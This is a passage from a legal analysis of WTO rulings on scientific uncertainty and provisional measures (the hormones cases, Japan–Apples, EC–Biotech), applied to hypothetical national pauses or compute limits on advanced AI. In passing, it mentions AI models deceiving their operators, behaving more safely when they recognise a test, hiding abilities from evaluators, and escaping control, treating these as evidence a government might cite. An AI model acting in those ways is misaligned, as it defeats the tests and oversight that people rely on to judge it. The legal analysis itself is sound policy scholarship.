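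The International Agency for Research on Cancer had published more alarming studies in 1987, which reviewed the cancer risk from whole categories of hormones. The Appellate Body accepted in paragraphs 199 and 200 that these reviews showed a general risk of cancer, and it called them relevant but not "sufficiently specific to the case at hand". They did not examine the residues left in meat from cattle given hormones for growth, which were the reason for the ban.

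There was hardly any evidence on MGA. The EC argued that MGA mimics progesterone, so research on progesterone and similar hormones should count. The WTO Appellate Body wanted to know how closely MGA resembled those hormones and how its residues would affect people who ate them, but no study in the case showed either. The EC lost on MGA even though the United States and Canada had declined to submit any assessment of it, saying the material was confidential. A government regulating AI could be in a similar position, since developers hold much of the evidence about their own models.

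The figure that best supported the EC's case came from Dr Lucier, one of the scientists advising the panel. He said that of every million women alive in the United States, Canada and Europe, about 110,000 would get breast cancer. Maybe several thousand of those cancers were related to oestrogens from outside the body, including those in eggs, plants and fungi. He estimated that one of the 110,000 would come from eating meat containing oestrogens given to promote growth, even if farmers used them as prescribed.

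The panel dismissed Dr Lucier's estimate as a statistical range of 0 to 1 in a million and "not a scientifically identified risk". The Appellate Body had rejected any minimum magnitude of risk, so it could hardly object to the size of the figure. It objected instead, in paragraph 198, that Dr Lucier did not claim to have based his opinion on research into hormone residues in meat, conducted by him or under his supervision. It considered a single divergent opinion of that kind insufficient to overturn the studies that had examined those residues and reached the opposite conclusion.

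In a footnote, the Appellate Body calculated that, if the one in a million estimate were realistic, up to 371 of the 371 million people living in the EU's member states in 1995 would get cancer. This count favours the EC because Dr Lucier had spoken of women, and excluding men and boys would roughly halve it. The calculation does show that the Appellate Body had noticed how many people such a small risk could affect across a large population. The estimate still did not justify the ban, because no specific research supported it. An eminent researcher's estimate of a 5 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe would face the same objection, even though it is 50,000 times larger.

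The EC might still have justified its ban by the risk of misuse. Its studies found the hormones safe only if farmers followed good practice, and the Appellate Body inferred that without good practice they "may or may not be" safe. But someone had to have assessed that danger. A committee of the European Parliament had looked into problems in the meat trade in the late 1980s, but the EC did not give the panel the original studies. One paper from a 1995 conference set out a theoretical framework for analysing abuse, but did not investigate the problems that had arisen in exporting countries or at European borders. The Appellate Body said the paper might at best be the beginning of an assessment.

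The burden of proof did not help the EC either. Under the SPS Agreement, the complainant must first make a case that a measure lacks a risk assessment. The panel wrongly put the initial burden on the EC, but the Appellate Body found that the United States and Canada had made their case anyway. A government invoking the health exceptions must prove its own defence, so evidence as weak as the EC's would help it even less.

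### What precaution added

The EC also invoked the precautionary principle, which it described as a general rule of customary international law, or at least a general principle of law. It argued that scientists around the world therefore did not need to agree on whether the risk existed or how large it was. The United States replied that precaution was more an "approach" than a principle, and Canada called it an emerging principle of law. The Appellate Body thought it unnecessary, and probably imprudent, to settle the principle's status in international law, and considered only how the principle relates to the SPS Agreement.

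The answer, in paragraphs 124 and 125, gave precaution a modest role. The agreement does not list the principle as a justification for measures that break its other rules. Some provisions reflect it, such as the right to choose a higher level of protection than international standards offer, and Article 5.7, which permits provisional measures while the evidence is insufficient. The EC had expressly declined to rely on Article 5.7. Unless the text says otherwise, a panel must interpret the treaty in the normal way, and the principle cannot override the duty to base a measure on a risk assessment.

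The Appellate Body did say that a panel deciding whether there is "sufficient scientific evidence" should bear in mind that responsible governments "commonly act from perspectives of prudence and precaution" where damage to health may be irreversible, and it gave loss of life as an example. A government defending a limit meant to prevent human extinction would surely quote this passage. But the passage helps only if there is evidence to weigh, and it did not help the EC, which had almost none on residues in meat.

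### The price of losing

The WTO cannot repeal a member's law. Its members adopted the ruling on 13 February 1998, and an arbitrator gave the EC 15 months to comply. On 12 May 1999, the day before the deadline, the EC announced that, given the first results of a new risk assessment, it could not lift the ban.

The complainants then asked for permission to retaliate. According to the WTO's *United States* (2008), the Appellate Body's report on the second hormones dispute, arbitrators put the harm to beef exports at US$116.8 million a year for the United States and Can$11.3 million for Canada. WTO members authorised retaliation up to those amounts on 26 July 1999. Within a week, both countries were charging import duties of 100 per cent on various European goods, so the beef ban also hurt European exporters in other industries.

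Europe's economy was large enough to afford US retaliation of US$116.8 million a year for a policy it cared about. Losing an AI case could cost much more. Arbitrators base the amount of retaliation on the trade that the complainant has lost, and the United States would lose far more than US$116.8 million a year if a large market shut out the leading American models.

### New studies and a second case

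To produce the assessment it had lacked, the EC commissioned 17 studies, and its scientific committee on veterinary measures and public health reviewed the evidence in 1999, 2000 and 2002. The committee concluded that all six hormones posed a risk to consumers, with evidence of varying strength, and was most concerned about children who had not reached puberty. It considered oestradiol-17β a complete carcinogen, one that can both start and promote tumours, and thought nobody could set a safe threshold for it.

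The committee also reviewed experiments that simulated careless misuse of hormones, such as placing an implant in the wrong part of the animal. These experiments showed that oestradiol and its breakdown products could reach from two to several hundred times their level in meat from untreated animals.

In September 2003, the EC adopted a new directive that permanently banned meat from cattle treated with oestradiol-17β and provisionally banned meat from cattle treated with the other five hormones while it sought more complete evidence. It then told the WTO that it had complied and that the retaliation should end. The United States and Canada refused to end it, so the EC became the complainant in the case known as *Continued Suspension*. In March 2008, a new panel again found the EC's scientific justification inadequate. The Appellate Body reversed that finding in October.

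### How far a panel may judge the science

The Appellate Body had said in 1998 that panels should make an "objective assessment of the facts", without redoing a government's work or deferring to it completely. This left panels a lot of discretion, and the *Continued Suspension* panel used it. It consulted six scientists and followed the majority on some questions. Where the experts were too divided for that, it chose the view that seemed most specific and best supported. It defended this approach by saying it was in no position to evaluate the underlying data itself.

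In paragraph 590 of the WTO's *United States* (2008), the Appellate Body narrowed the role of panels. The government assesses the risk, and the panel may decide only whether "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence" support the assessment, not whether it is correct.

Under paragraph 591, the panel first identifies the science the government relied on and checks that it comes from a qualified and respected source. The science may represent a minority view, but it must be rigorous enough to count as legitimate by the standards of the relevant scientific community. The panel then considers whether the government's reasoning is objective and coherent, and whether the evidence supports its conclusions. Finally, the panel must decide whether those conclusions are sufficient to warrant the measure. It may consult experts at every stage, but may not use them to test whether the experts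 would have reached the same conclusions as the government.

Dr Guttenplan, one of the panel's experts, thought that the EC had done a thorough job of identifying the potential for harm from oestradiol in treated meat. But he called the evidence that the harm occurs weak, and said there were basically no studies comparing people who ate treated meat with similar people who ate untreated meat. His testimony gave the EC little support before a panel looking for the best science, but it was valuable under the Appellate Body's test, because the EC had to evaluate only a possibility. The Appellate Body faulted the panel for summarising his testimony without explaining why it failed to support the EC.

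The EC held that no safe threshold for oestradiol could be identified, while the United States and Canada held that there was one and that the residues in meat fell below it. Dr Cogliano, another expert, said that the evidence had demonstrated neither position and that each side was interpreting the data through its own assumptions. The Appellate Body thought the panel should have considered whether his comments meant that the EC's view had some acceptance among scientists, even if most of them rejected it.

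The panel had also noted that three experts, including Dr Guttenplan, saw no appreciable risk of cancer from oestradiol residues in meat. They could not guarantee that the risk was zero, but they thought it was too small to calculate. The WTO Appellate Body replied that it was not the job of the panel or its experts to determine whether an appreciable risk existed. A government that feared AI catastrophe would welcome this position, because the experts advising a panel might well not share that fear.

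The Appellate Body found that the institutional affiliations of two of the panel's six experts, Dr Boisseau and Dr Boobis, had compromised the panel's independence and denied the EC due process. A panel in an AI dispute might have even more trouble finding independent experts, since many people who know the most advanced models well have worked for the companies that make them or for groups that want to restrict them.

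The test still does not let a government win simply by producing a scientist who agrees with it. The EC had asked for panels to look only for some reasonable scientific basis, and the Appellate Body recalled that it had rejected a similar request in 1998. A panel can still find that the source is disreputable, that the reasoning is incoherent or that the conclusions do not justify such a severe measure.

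The EC did not win the case either. The Appellate Body found the panel's analysis so flawed, and the facts so contested, that it could not itself decide whether either the permanent or the provisional ban complied with the SPS Agreement. The 1998 ruling remained in effect, and the Appellate Body recommended that the parties start new proceedings to decide whether the EC had complied with it.

Europe instead settled with the United States in 2009 and Canada in 2011. It kept its ban but let in more duty-free beef from untreated cattle, and the two countries ended their retaliation. No WTO tribunal decided whether the new European studies were good enough. The more generous test of 2008 is still good authority for how a panel should work, but the dispute contains no example of a ban that passed it.

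### Ascertainable and specific

The 2008 report relaxed how panels review science but kept two conditions for unproven dangers. Under paragraph 530, the risk must be ascertainable, and the assessment must be specific about the harm and what might cause it. If an assessment finds no ascertainable risk, the SPS Agreement does not allow a measure.

A government shows that a risk is ascertainable by identifying the harm and evaluating the possibility that it will happen. The Appellate Body agreed with Canada that this means asking whether the harm "could ever occur", and repeated that the answer need not be a number. It also said that risk makes little sense without some indication of potentiality, so the assessor needs a reason to believe the harm is possible, beyond the fact that no one can prove it impossible.

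A risk can be more than theoretical without being proven. In the case about apples, the Appellate Body had warned against completely equating scientific prudence with theoretical uncertainty. A scientist who has found a way a substance could damage cells, but cannot say how often it does so in people, has found more than the uncertainty present in all science. A government's desire for safety cannot replace such a finding. The EC said it aimed for "no (avoidable) risk", but the Appellate Body held that a government's chosen level of protection cannot predetermine the results of its risk assessment.

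Specificity means connecting a harm with a cause. The WTO Appellate Body repeated an example from the apples case, that the "risk of cancer" has no significance by itself under the SPS Agreement, but the "risk of cancer from smoking cigarettes" does. For oestradiol, the EC had to evaluate whether cancer and the other harms it feared could arise from residues in the meat of cattle treated with the hormone to promote growth.

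The EC objected that this amounted to requiring proof of direct causation. The Appellate Body disagreed. The EC only had to show that the residues were one of the factors contributing to the possible harm, and did not have to separate their effect from that of other sources of the hormone. It also did not have to experiment on people, which would be unethical with a substance that may be toxic, and could instead extrapolate from laboratory animals or use other means. But it could not use the difficulty of the research as an excuse for not examining the connection.

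"Human extinction from AI" names a harm and a very broad cause, much as "cancer from hormones" does, and the EC's general studies of cancer and hormones did not satisfy the Appellate Body in 1998. A respondent therefore has another reason to define the hazard narrowly, as it might already do to rely on *EC–Asbestos*.

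## Provisional measures and moratoria when evidence is insufficient

The EC defended its provisional ban on meat treated with five of the six hormones under Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement, which allows a temporary restriction while scientific evidence is insufficient. A government that wanted to pause advanced AI would probably make a similar argument, that the models should stay off the market until someone knows how dangerous they are. Article 5.7 could not justify an AI pause, since the SPS Agreement does not govern AI, but much of what WTO tribunals have said about governments that act before the evidence is sufficient comes from disputes about that article.

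### The four conditions

Prévost (2005), in *What Role for the Precautionary Principle in WTO Law after Japan-Apples?*, gives the example of harbour officials who discover insects as a shipment of farm produce arrives. They quarantine the shipment at once and inspect it afterwards. The negotiators of the SPS Agreement wrote Article 5.7 to permit temporary action of this kind.

A government must meet two conditions to adopt a provisional measure and two more to keep it. The WTO Appellate Body held in a 1999 report on Japanese import rules for fruit and nuts that a measure is in breach if it fails any one of the four.

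The relevant scientific evidence must be insufficient, which means that it does not allow an adequate quantitative or qualitative risk assessment. Prévost points out that the relevant evidence is all the evidence about the risk, including studies that contradict the government. A government therefore cannot show that the evidence is insufficient by ignoring those studies.

The government must also base the measure on "available pertinent information", which can come from international organisations or other countries' measures. In *Continued Suspension*, the second hormones case, the WTO Appellate Body explained that there must be some evidence of a possible risk and a rational relationship between that evidence and the restriction. A government therefore cannot justify even a temporary measure by a lack of knowledge alone.

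Once the measure is in force, the government has to look for the information it lacks. It should be able to name the gaps and the steps it will take to fill them, though it need not promise results. Japan failed this condition in the 1999 case. It expected exporters to test their quarantine treatment separately on each variety of apple, cherry, nectarine and walnut. The WTO Appellate Body held that the information a government seeks must be germane to assessing the risk, and none of the information Japan had collected addressed whether the variety made any difference to the treatment. A government that paused AI and then funded AI safety research in general could fail in the same way if none of the research examined the danger that prompted the pause.

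Finally, the government must review the measure within a reasonable period, which depends on the measure and on how hard the missing information is to get. Japan's duty to review had existed only since 1 January 1995, but the panel thought the information relatively easy to collect and found that Japan had already taken too long. Prévost infers that a provisional measure can last much longer if the science develops slowly or the harm would appear only in the long term. According to *Continued Suspension*, a panel should take the urgency of an emergency into account when it judges the government's research and review.

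### Why uncertainty is not enough

In *Japan–Apples*, the United States challenged Japan's precautions against fire blight, a bacterial plant disease. Japan accepted American apples only from disease-free orchards that had a 500-metre buffer zone and at least three inspections a year. The panel found that evidence had accumulated over 200 years of studies and practical experience. This evidence indicated that the risk from the fruit was negligible, and the panel's experts had strong and increasing confidence in it.

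Japan argued that Article 5.7 should cover "unresolved uncertainty", the doubt that remains after a great deal of research, as well as uncertainty about a newly discovered risk. The WTO Appellate Body disagreed in paragraph 184 of its 2003 report, reasoning that the article refers to insufficient evidence, not scientific uncertainty, and that the two are not interchangeable.

Under paragraph 185, this is less strict than it sounds. A large body of research can still be insufficient if it has produced no reliable or conclusive results, so the number of published studies does not settle the matter. A panel has to ask whether anyone could assess the risk from them. Japan had not persuaded the panel that the research on fire blight was inconclusive.

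Japan at first eased only three of its requirements, and a second panel found that the revised rules still broke the SPS Agreement. Prévost reports that Japan eventually dropped all of the rules except the parts that ensured the apples were mature and free of symptoms.

### Experts who disagree and experts who do not know

Suppose a government is worried about a sweetener and a preservative. Researchers have published sixty studies of the sweetener, some following consumers for decades. Fifteen of the twenty leading toxicologists conclude from these studies that it is harmless, and the other five that it causes a small number of cancers. The preservative went on sale last year. One laboratory has found that it damages cells in a dish, and nobody has measured how much of it people absorb.

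The government can assess the risk from the sweetener, because the studies support two reasoned conclusions. *Continued Suspension* says in paragraph 542 that scientific controversy does not by itself make evidence insufficient. The government may side with the five toxicologists, if they are qualified and respected, and write a risk assessment that supports a permanent ban, but it may not skip the assessment by calling the ban provisional. It could ban the preservative provisionally, because nobody can yet write an adequate risk assessment for it and the cell study gives reason to suspect harm.

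The two situations can overlap, because paragraph 542 also lets a government act provisionally on a qualified and respected view that the existing evidence does not permit a sufficiently objective assessment. If the five toxicologists had said that all sixty studies were too badly designed to show anything either way, the government could have relied on their view to ban the sweetener provisionally.

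The danger that future AI models escape human control seems more like the preservative than the sweetener. As with the sweetener, prominent experts disagree about catastrophic AI risk and publish their reasons, but many of them disagree about models that nobody has built, whereas the toxicologists disagree about what sixty studies show. The danger that today's models help somebody make a biological weapon is easier to study, since testers can measure how much help a model gives. A panel might well expect a government to assess that danger properly before restricting trade because of it.

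If the respondent tells the panel that respected researchers have assessed the chance of a catastrophe and found it high, it undermines its claim that nobody can assess the risk. If it says that nobody knows anything, the complainant will ask what pertinent information supports the pause. The respondent needs evidence between these extremes, such as tests in which a model deceived its operators, and an explanation of why those tests do not yet support a full assessment. Japan argued that its evidence was sufficient and, in the alternative, that it was insufficient, and lost on both arguments.

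### When new findings unsettle old ones

Evidence about AI also becomes outdated quickly, because an assessment of last year's models may not cover this year's. A similar problem arose in *Continued Suspension*. The United States and Canada argued that the evidence was sufficient because an expert committee of two United Nations agencies had already assessed all six hormones. But both accepted that it could become insufficient later. The United States gave the example of a new pathway by which the harm might occur, and Canada gave the example of harm at lower doses than scientists had expected.

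The panel had required a "critical mass" of new evidence that called the fundamentals of earlier knowledge into question. The WTO Appellate Body reversed this because the test would have limited Article 5.7 to scientific revolutions, which are rare. Under paragraph 567, new evidence from a qualified and respected source is enough if it casts doubt on whether the existing evidence still permits an objective assessment. Small advances do not cast such doubt, and neither does the mere possibility of further research, since scientists can always do more.

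For example, Klein and colleagues developed a way of measuring oestradiol that was 100 times more sensitive than the usual method. Their 1994 study found much lower natural levels in children before puberty than earlier studies had. If children produce less of the hormone themselves, the same residue in a steak matters more. Dr Sippell, one of the panel's experts, called such methods a "quantum leap". Dr Boobis objected that nobody had adequately validated the new method, but he accepted that boys' levels were probably lower than scientists had thought.

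The panel rejected the study, partly because it measured only oestradiol, while the provisional ban covered the other five hormones. The Appellate Body thought the panel had applied too strict a standard and should have explored whether the finding mattered for the other hormones, but it did not rule on the ban itself.

Klein and colleagues raised doubts about the instruments behind the earlier assessments. A finding that AI models behave more safely when they recognise a test would raise the same kind of doubt about past safety evaluations, even though it would not show how dangerous the models are. A respondent could argue that, because of this finding, evidence that was once sufficient no longer is. The complainant would answer that developers should fix the tests and repeat the evaluations, which is a good answer if the developers know how to fix them.

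The panel had also held that a government's chosen level of protection must have no influence on whether the evidence is sufficient. In paragraphs 550 and 551, the Appellate Body disagreed and accepted that a government seeking more safety than an international standard provides may need research that was not done for that standard. The chosen level of protection still does not settle whether the evidence is sufficient, and the inquiry must remain rigorous and objective. For example, a thousand test runs of an AI system without a failure might satisfy a government that tolerates one failure in a hundred, but would give little assurance to one that tolerates one in a million.

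### The moratorium on genetically modified crops

The closest precedent for a pause on a new technology is *EC–Biotech*. In May 2003, the United States, Canada and Argentina complained that the European Communities (EC) had stopped approving genetically modified crops. They did not challenge the EC's approval law, only the failure to complete the procedure it laid down. The EC denied that any general moratorium existed. But according to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the US trade representative's page on the case, the panel found that one had been in effect from June 1999 to August 2003. Nobody had formally adopted it. According to the summary by InforMEA, an environmental law database, five member states, the European Commission or both had prevented approvals.

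The panel treated the moratorium as a procedural decision to delay final decisions on approval, rather than as a food safety measure, so the EC did not need a risk assessment to support it. The EC still lost because the SPS Agreement requires governments to complete approval procedures "without undue delay".

Oliva and Zarrilli (2007), in *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case*, explain that the panel cared more about the reason for a delay than about its length. A government may take the time it reasonably needs to determine with adequate confidence whether a product meets its requirements. An application for a genetically modified potato had been pending for more than seven years, yet the panel was not convinced that the delay was undue. It did find undue delays for 24 of 27 products, according to *Decision on EU Biotech Strengthens WTO Rules Based System*, an article by Global Farmer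 Network, which supports biotech crops.

The panel considered and rejected two possible justifications for the general moratorium. The first was that existing law was inadequate and that Europe was preparing stricter rules on labelling and traceability. The panel replied that rules not yet adopted were not requirements, and that the EC could have attached similar conditions to individual approvals. The second was that the science was still evolving and called for caution. The panel accepted that an approval authority may be cautious, but only within reasonable limits, because otherwise caution would "swallow the discipline". Insufficient science did not prevent the EC from reaching a decision on an application.

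The superintelligence ban proposed in the US Congress resembles the European moratorium in that its pause would last until a new federal department had written safety rules. Congress would have enacted this pause openly, unlike the European one. But a complainant could still compare it with Europe's wait for better legislation, and the comparison would become more convincing each year the department produced no rules. The SPS rule on undue delay does not apply to AI, but Article VI of the GATS has a milder counterpart, which requires licensing authorities to decide on complete applications within a reasonable period in the sectors a member has opened.

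The ruling does not make every moratorium unlawful. The *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* by the Oakland Institute, an advocacy group, notes that the panel dismissed all the other claims against the general moratorium, and concludes that a pause on genetically modified organisms may be justifiable in some circumstances. The panel's narrow reasoning supports that conclusion, but it also means the panel never decided whether Europe had a good scientific reason to pause.

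The panel did examine the science behind separate bans by Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg on particular crops that the EC had already approved. European law allowed such safeguard bans, and the EC defended them as provisional. The WTO's announcement, reproduced in the University of Reading's *WTO News Item, 29 September 2006* (2006), says that the panel found all of them in breach because none was based on a proper risk assessment. The EC could not rely on Article 5.7, since nothing in the record showed that the evidence was insufficient for such an assessment. According to the Global Farmer Network, the EU approval process had already considered the risks of these crops and found them acceptable.

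If the EU evaluated an AI model and allowed it onto the market, a member state that then banned it would face much the same difficulty. Two years after *EC–Biotech*, the Appellate Body held in *Continued Suspension* that an existing assessment is evidence, but not conclusive evidence, that the scientific evidence is sufficient. This would help the state a little, but it would still have to say what the earlier evaluation had missed.

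Canada and Argentina later settled with the EU and agreed to hold regular talks about market access for biotech crops. But the Congressional Research Service's *Agricultural Biotechnology* (2010) reported that American officials were still criticising European approvals and that Congress might debate whether to seek retaliation.

### Writing a pause that can end

A government that wants to defend an AI pause as a response to insufficient evidence should say so in the law and state what it does not know. Citing "the risks of advanced AI" would be too vague. A statute that sets a provisional compute limit could instead list two open questions, namely whether models trained with more than 10^26 operations give untrained people much more help with making pathogens than smaller models do, and whether existing tests can catch a model that hides its abilities. It could assign each question to a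 named institute, with a budget and a timetable. The government could then show a panel that it was looking for the right information, which Japan could not do in 1999.

The law should also set a review date. Article 5.7 requires a review but not an expiry date, though an expiry clause would help the respondent defend the limit. If the limit lapsed after two years unless the legislature renewed it on the basis of a published review, the respondent would have good evidence that it meant the restriction to be temporary. A temporary limit also restricts trade less than a permanent one, which would help when a tribunal weighed whether the limit was necessary. The period is difficult to choose because two years may be too short to develop a reliable test, yet it is a long time in an industry that releases new models every few months.

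The law also needs to say what would lift the pause. A good condition would be that two independent teams test a model above the limit and find that it gives no more help with pathogens than the models already on sale. This would be better than "until AI is proven safe", because theoretical uncertainty never goes away. If the teams found this, the government would have to accept the result. If it renewed the pause anyway without a new reason, the complainant could argue that the research was never meant to inform the decision. Politicians who want superintelligence banned for good may dislike a lifting condition for this reason, but they would do better to defend a permanent ban openly.

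### Studying models that nobody may build

The two teams cannot test a model above the limit unless somebody has trained one. A ban on developing such models therefore also forbids the experiments that might show the ban to be unnecessary. A compute limit that forbids only their supply avoids this problem, since a developer may still train one and give researchers access to it. Similarly, the EC could keep hormone-treated beef out of the shops and still commission 17 studies. The WTO Appellate Body described insufficient evidence as a transitory state, which lasts only until the government obtains what it needs for a more objective assessment. A complainant would argue that a ban on development makes that state permanent.

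The respondent could reply that smaller models can supply some of the evidence. Researchers could train models with 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 operations, measure a dangerous ability in each, and see how fast it grows. Tribunals have accepted extrapolation before, from high doses of asbestos to low ones and, in principle, from laboratory animals to people. The method would mislead if an ability appeared suddenly at a larger size, and the parties' experts would argue about whether that could happen. Smaller models are more clearly useful for checking the tests. One team can train a small model to hide an ability, and a second team can try to find it.

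The law could license a few laboratories to train a large model, with no internet access and no customers, for questions that only such a model can answer. The complainant would ask why a licensed company could not sell access to the same model under strict supervision. If the government fears misuse, it can reply convincingly that a dozen vetted researchers are less dangerous than millions of customers. If it fears that the model will escape control, its answer is much weaker, because training the model for research creates the same risk that the ban is meant to prevent. The licences would also have to be open to foreign laboratories on equal terms.

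Article 5.7 requires a government to seek information but does not require it to succeed. When a panel decides how soon the government must review its measure, difficult research weighs in favour of allowing more time. By analogy, a respondent could defend quite a long pause while questions remained open if it had funded the research that can be done on small and contained models. It could hardly cite the difficulty of the research if it had funded none of it.

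## Whether food-safety precedents and the precautionary principle carry over to AI

The WTO's most detailed rulings on scientific uncertainty interpret the SPS Agreement, which does not cover AI. If a government defended a compute limit or a model ban under the health exceptions, each side would want to use the parts of those rulings that helped its case. *Trading Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a book chapter on AI and trade rules, notes that the trade system already has some experience of judging the risks of new technologies, including through the precautionary principle. Whether a panel could apply that experience to AI depends first on how closely food-safety law and the health exceptions are related.

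### The case for borrowing

In *EC–Asbestos*, the Appellate Body followed food-safety law in holding that a government does not have to quantify the risk and may rely on divergent scientific opinion. It did not explain at length why reasoning about beef should apply to a ban on asbestos.

According to its preamble, the SPS Agreement elaborates the GATT's rules on food safety and on animal and plant health, particularly Article XX(b). Orellana (2009) also draws this link in *Evolving WTO Law Concerning Health, Safety and Environmental Measures*. If the agreement spells out what Article XX(b) requires for food, a lawyer can argue that it is good evidence of what the same words require for other products.

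A panel relied on the link between Article XX(b) and the SPS Agreement in a dispute over American restrictions on Chinese poultry. It found that the restrictions lacked scientific evidence and a risk assessment, and it could not see how Article XX(b) might justify a measure that failed the SPS Agreement's more detailed rules. A complainant in an AI case would cite that ruling, but it concerned a measure covered by the SPS Agreement, which does not apply to limits on AI. Rangel lists the poultry case, the first hormones case and *EC–Biotech* among the eight cases in which tribunals never reached the substance of a general exception. None of the three therefore shows how a tribunal would have assessed the evidence under Article XX(b) alone.

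The respondent could also use the preamble in its own defence. Rangel describes the SPS Agreement as adding obligations beyond those governments accepted in the GATT in 1947. If the duty to base a measure on a risk assessment was new in 1995, it cannot have been part of Article XX(b) all along. Orellana notes that the SPS Agreement leaves health measures outside its scope to the GATT and the TBT Agreement, and connects its strict tests with the long record of protectionism in agriculture. There is no such record for AI models, though a complainant would answer that governments have at least as much reason to favour their own AI companies as their own farmers.

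### What the health exceptions leave out

Neither health exception requires a government to carry out a risk assessment. *Navigating International Services Trade During Health Emergencies* (2022), a law review article prompted by COVID-19, notes that the words "science", "scientific" and "risk" do not appear in the GATS. The article treats this as a defect because it leaves governments without guidance on making science-based decisions, but the omission would help a respondent. Suppose a parliament bans an AI model after hearing from researchers, without a formal risk assessment. The government could lose for that reason alone under the SPS Agreement, but under the health exceptions it could present test results, testimony and other countries' findings to the panel and argue that together they prove a danger.

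A government defending a ban would still have to prove a risk. The complainant could reach much the same position as the hormones rulings without citing them, by asking how a ban can be "necessary to protect" life from a harm that nobody can describe or trace to a cause. The rule against relying on theoretical uncertainty and the demand for a specific connection between the harm and its source therefore probably carry over in substance. The only requirement that clearly does not carry over is the one to put the evidence in a particular kind of document.

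A government would be wise to write a risk assessment anyway. The limited review that the Appellate Body prescribed in *Continued Suspension* protects reasoning that the government has set out. If the respondent submits only studies, the panel has no reasoning to defer to and must make its own finding about the danger. The complainant would say that limited review belongs to the SPS Agreement, where governments receive it because they have done the required assessment. A respondent that had written one voluntarily would have a good answer, since it would have done the same work.

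The state that invokes the exception bears the burden of proof, which favours the complainant, as Gola notes in *Right to Health in GATS* (2020).

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced. For example, two qualified teams might test whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen and reach opposite conclusions, leaving the panel unable to tell which is right. In a food-safety case, the complainant might fail because it had not shown that the government's position lacked support. Under the health exceptions, the government bears the burden of proof, so the panel's doubt counts against it. The rule on divergent opinion lets the government rely in good faith on the team that found the model could help, but the government would still have to show that those findings justify a ban.

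### Two readings of a silence

The health exceptions also have no counterpart to Article 5.7, which lets a government restrict trade provisionally while the scientific evidence is insufficient. A complainant would argue that this omission was deliberate, because WTO members wrote a permission for provisional measures on food and attached conditions to it. If a government could get the same permission from Article XX(b) without meeting those conditions, the WTO would control temporary food restrictions more tightly than temporary restrictions on anything else. On this reading, a government defending an AI pause would get no allowance for insufficient evidence.

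The respondent would answer that Article 5.7 is an exemption from a prohibition that the health exceptions do not contain. The SPS Agreement forbids governments to maintain measures without sufficient scientific evidence, so it needs an exemption for cases in which that evidence is not yet available. The Appellate Body has called Article 5.7 a "qualified exemption" from that prohibition. Under Article XX(b), the only question is whether a measure is necessary, and a panel can decide that as easily for a temporary measure as for a permanent one.

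For goods, the timing helps the respondent. The drafters of the GATT wrote Article XX(b) in the 1940s, nearly half a century before the SPS Agreement, so their silence on provisional measures cannot have been a response to Article 5.7. The timing is less helpful for services, because governments concluded the GATS in the same package as the SPS Agreement and could have included a similar clause. But they copied the wording of the GATT exception, which suggests that they were not thinking about provisional measures at all.

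The respondent's reading seems the better one, because it explains why Article 5.7 exists, but it helps less in practice than it first appears. Article 5.7 gives a government that meets its conditions a defined right to act on incomplete evidence. The health exceptions give no such right, and if a government announces that its evidence is insufficient, the complainant will say that the government has admitted failing to prove necessity. The respondent would have to present the same facts differently. It could say that the evidence establishes a danger of unknown size, and that a temporary limit is necessary until somebody measures the danger.

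### An unused exception for services

If a company supplies its AI model over the internet, the respondent will probably need to invoke GATS Article XIV(b). Gola notes that its wording is identical to that of GATT Article XX(b), so the obvious reading is that the two mean the same thing. No tribunal had tested this by the end of 2021. Rangel's breakdown of the exceptions that tribunals analysed from 1995 to 2021 has no entry for Article XIV(b). *Navigating International Services Trade During Health Emergencies* counted about 31 disputes up to July 2021 in which the complainant cited the GATS. Respondents relied on Article XIV in only three of them and lost each time.

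The closest any tribunal came was *US–Gambling*. The United States argued that its ban on remote gambling was necessary to "protect health and morals", but it did not invoke Article XIV(b) separately. The panel listed health among the American concerns, along with money laundering, fraud and gambling by minors, but decided the case under Article XIV(a), which covers public morals and public order. Antigua objected on appeal that the panel should not have considered health. According to *Navigating International Services Trade During Health Emergencies*, the Appellate Body found no error in the panel's considering it, but did not say whether the ban was necessary to protect health.

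A respondent can still rely on *US–Gambling*. The Appellate Body held in paragraph 291 that decisions under GATT Article XX are relevant to GATS Article XIV, and in paragraph 292 it applied the same order of analysis to both. The word "necessary" appears in both treaties and should mean the same in each. A government banning an AI service could therefore use the reasoning in *EC–Asbestos* about the importance of human life, a government's freedom to choose its level of protection, and alternatives that would leave the danger in place.

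Food-safety law is less directly applicable to AI services. The SPS Agreement is one of the agreements on goods, and its preamble presents it as elaborating the GATT and does not mention services. To use the hormones rulings in a dispute over a chatbot, a lawyer would have to link them to GATT Article XX(b) through the asbestos ruling, and then to GATS Article XIV(b) through the gambling ruling. The rule on divergent scientific opinion should carry over, because the Appellate Body has already applied it to Article XX(b). The complainant would find it harder to import the SPS Agreement's more technical requirements, and would do better to base its argument on the word "necessary".

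*Navigating International Services Trade During Health Emergencies* suggests that the lack of cases may be due to governments not wanting to challenge health measures they may need themselves. The pandemic is consistent with this explanation. The WTO Secretariat recorded 93 COVID-19 measures affecting trade in services, some easing trade and others restricting it, yet the article found no dispute over a measure taken in a health emergency. Governments might be more willing to challenge an AI ban that few of them planned to copy.

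*International Trade Law and Data Ethics* (2021), a chapter on rules for data-driven technology, argues that panels can interpret Article XIV of the GATS in an evolutionary way, so that its existing terms cover new concerns. It mentions that a ban on commercial facial recognition software might conflict with a government's GATS commitments, and it concentrates on the exceptions for public morals, public order and compliance with domestic laws such as privacy laws. A government that feared mass deaths would not need an evolutionary reading, because the exception for protecting human life plainly covers them.

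### How precaution could enter a WTO case

The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It covers only environmental damage and calls only for cost-effective measures. Neither health exception mentions precaution, and a respondent could not plead the principle as a separate defence because, as Gola explains, panels apply the WTO agreements and may use other international law only to interpret them. A government must therefore first find a WTO provision that supports its measure.

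WTO tribunals follow the interpretive rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Article 31(3)(c) requires interpreters to take into account "any relevant rules of international law applicable in the relations between the parties". The *EC–Biotech* panel took "the parties" to mean all WTO members, so it did not have to consider the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on genetically modified organisms that incorporates precaution, because the complainants had not ratified it. An AI treaty is also unlikely to have every WTO member as a party. The argument for interpreting WTO law in light of precaution would be much stronger if precaution had become customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

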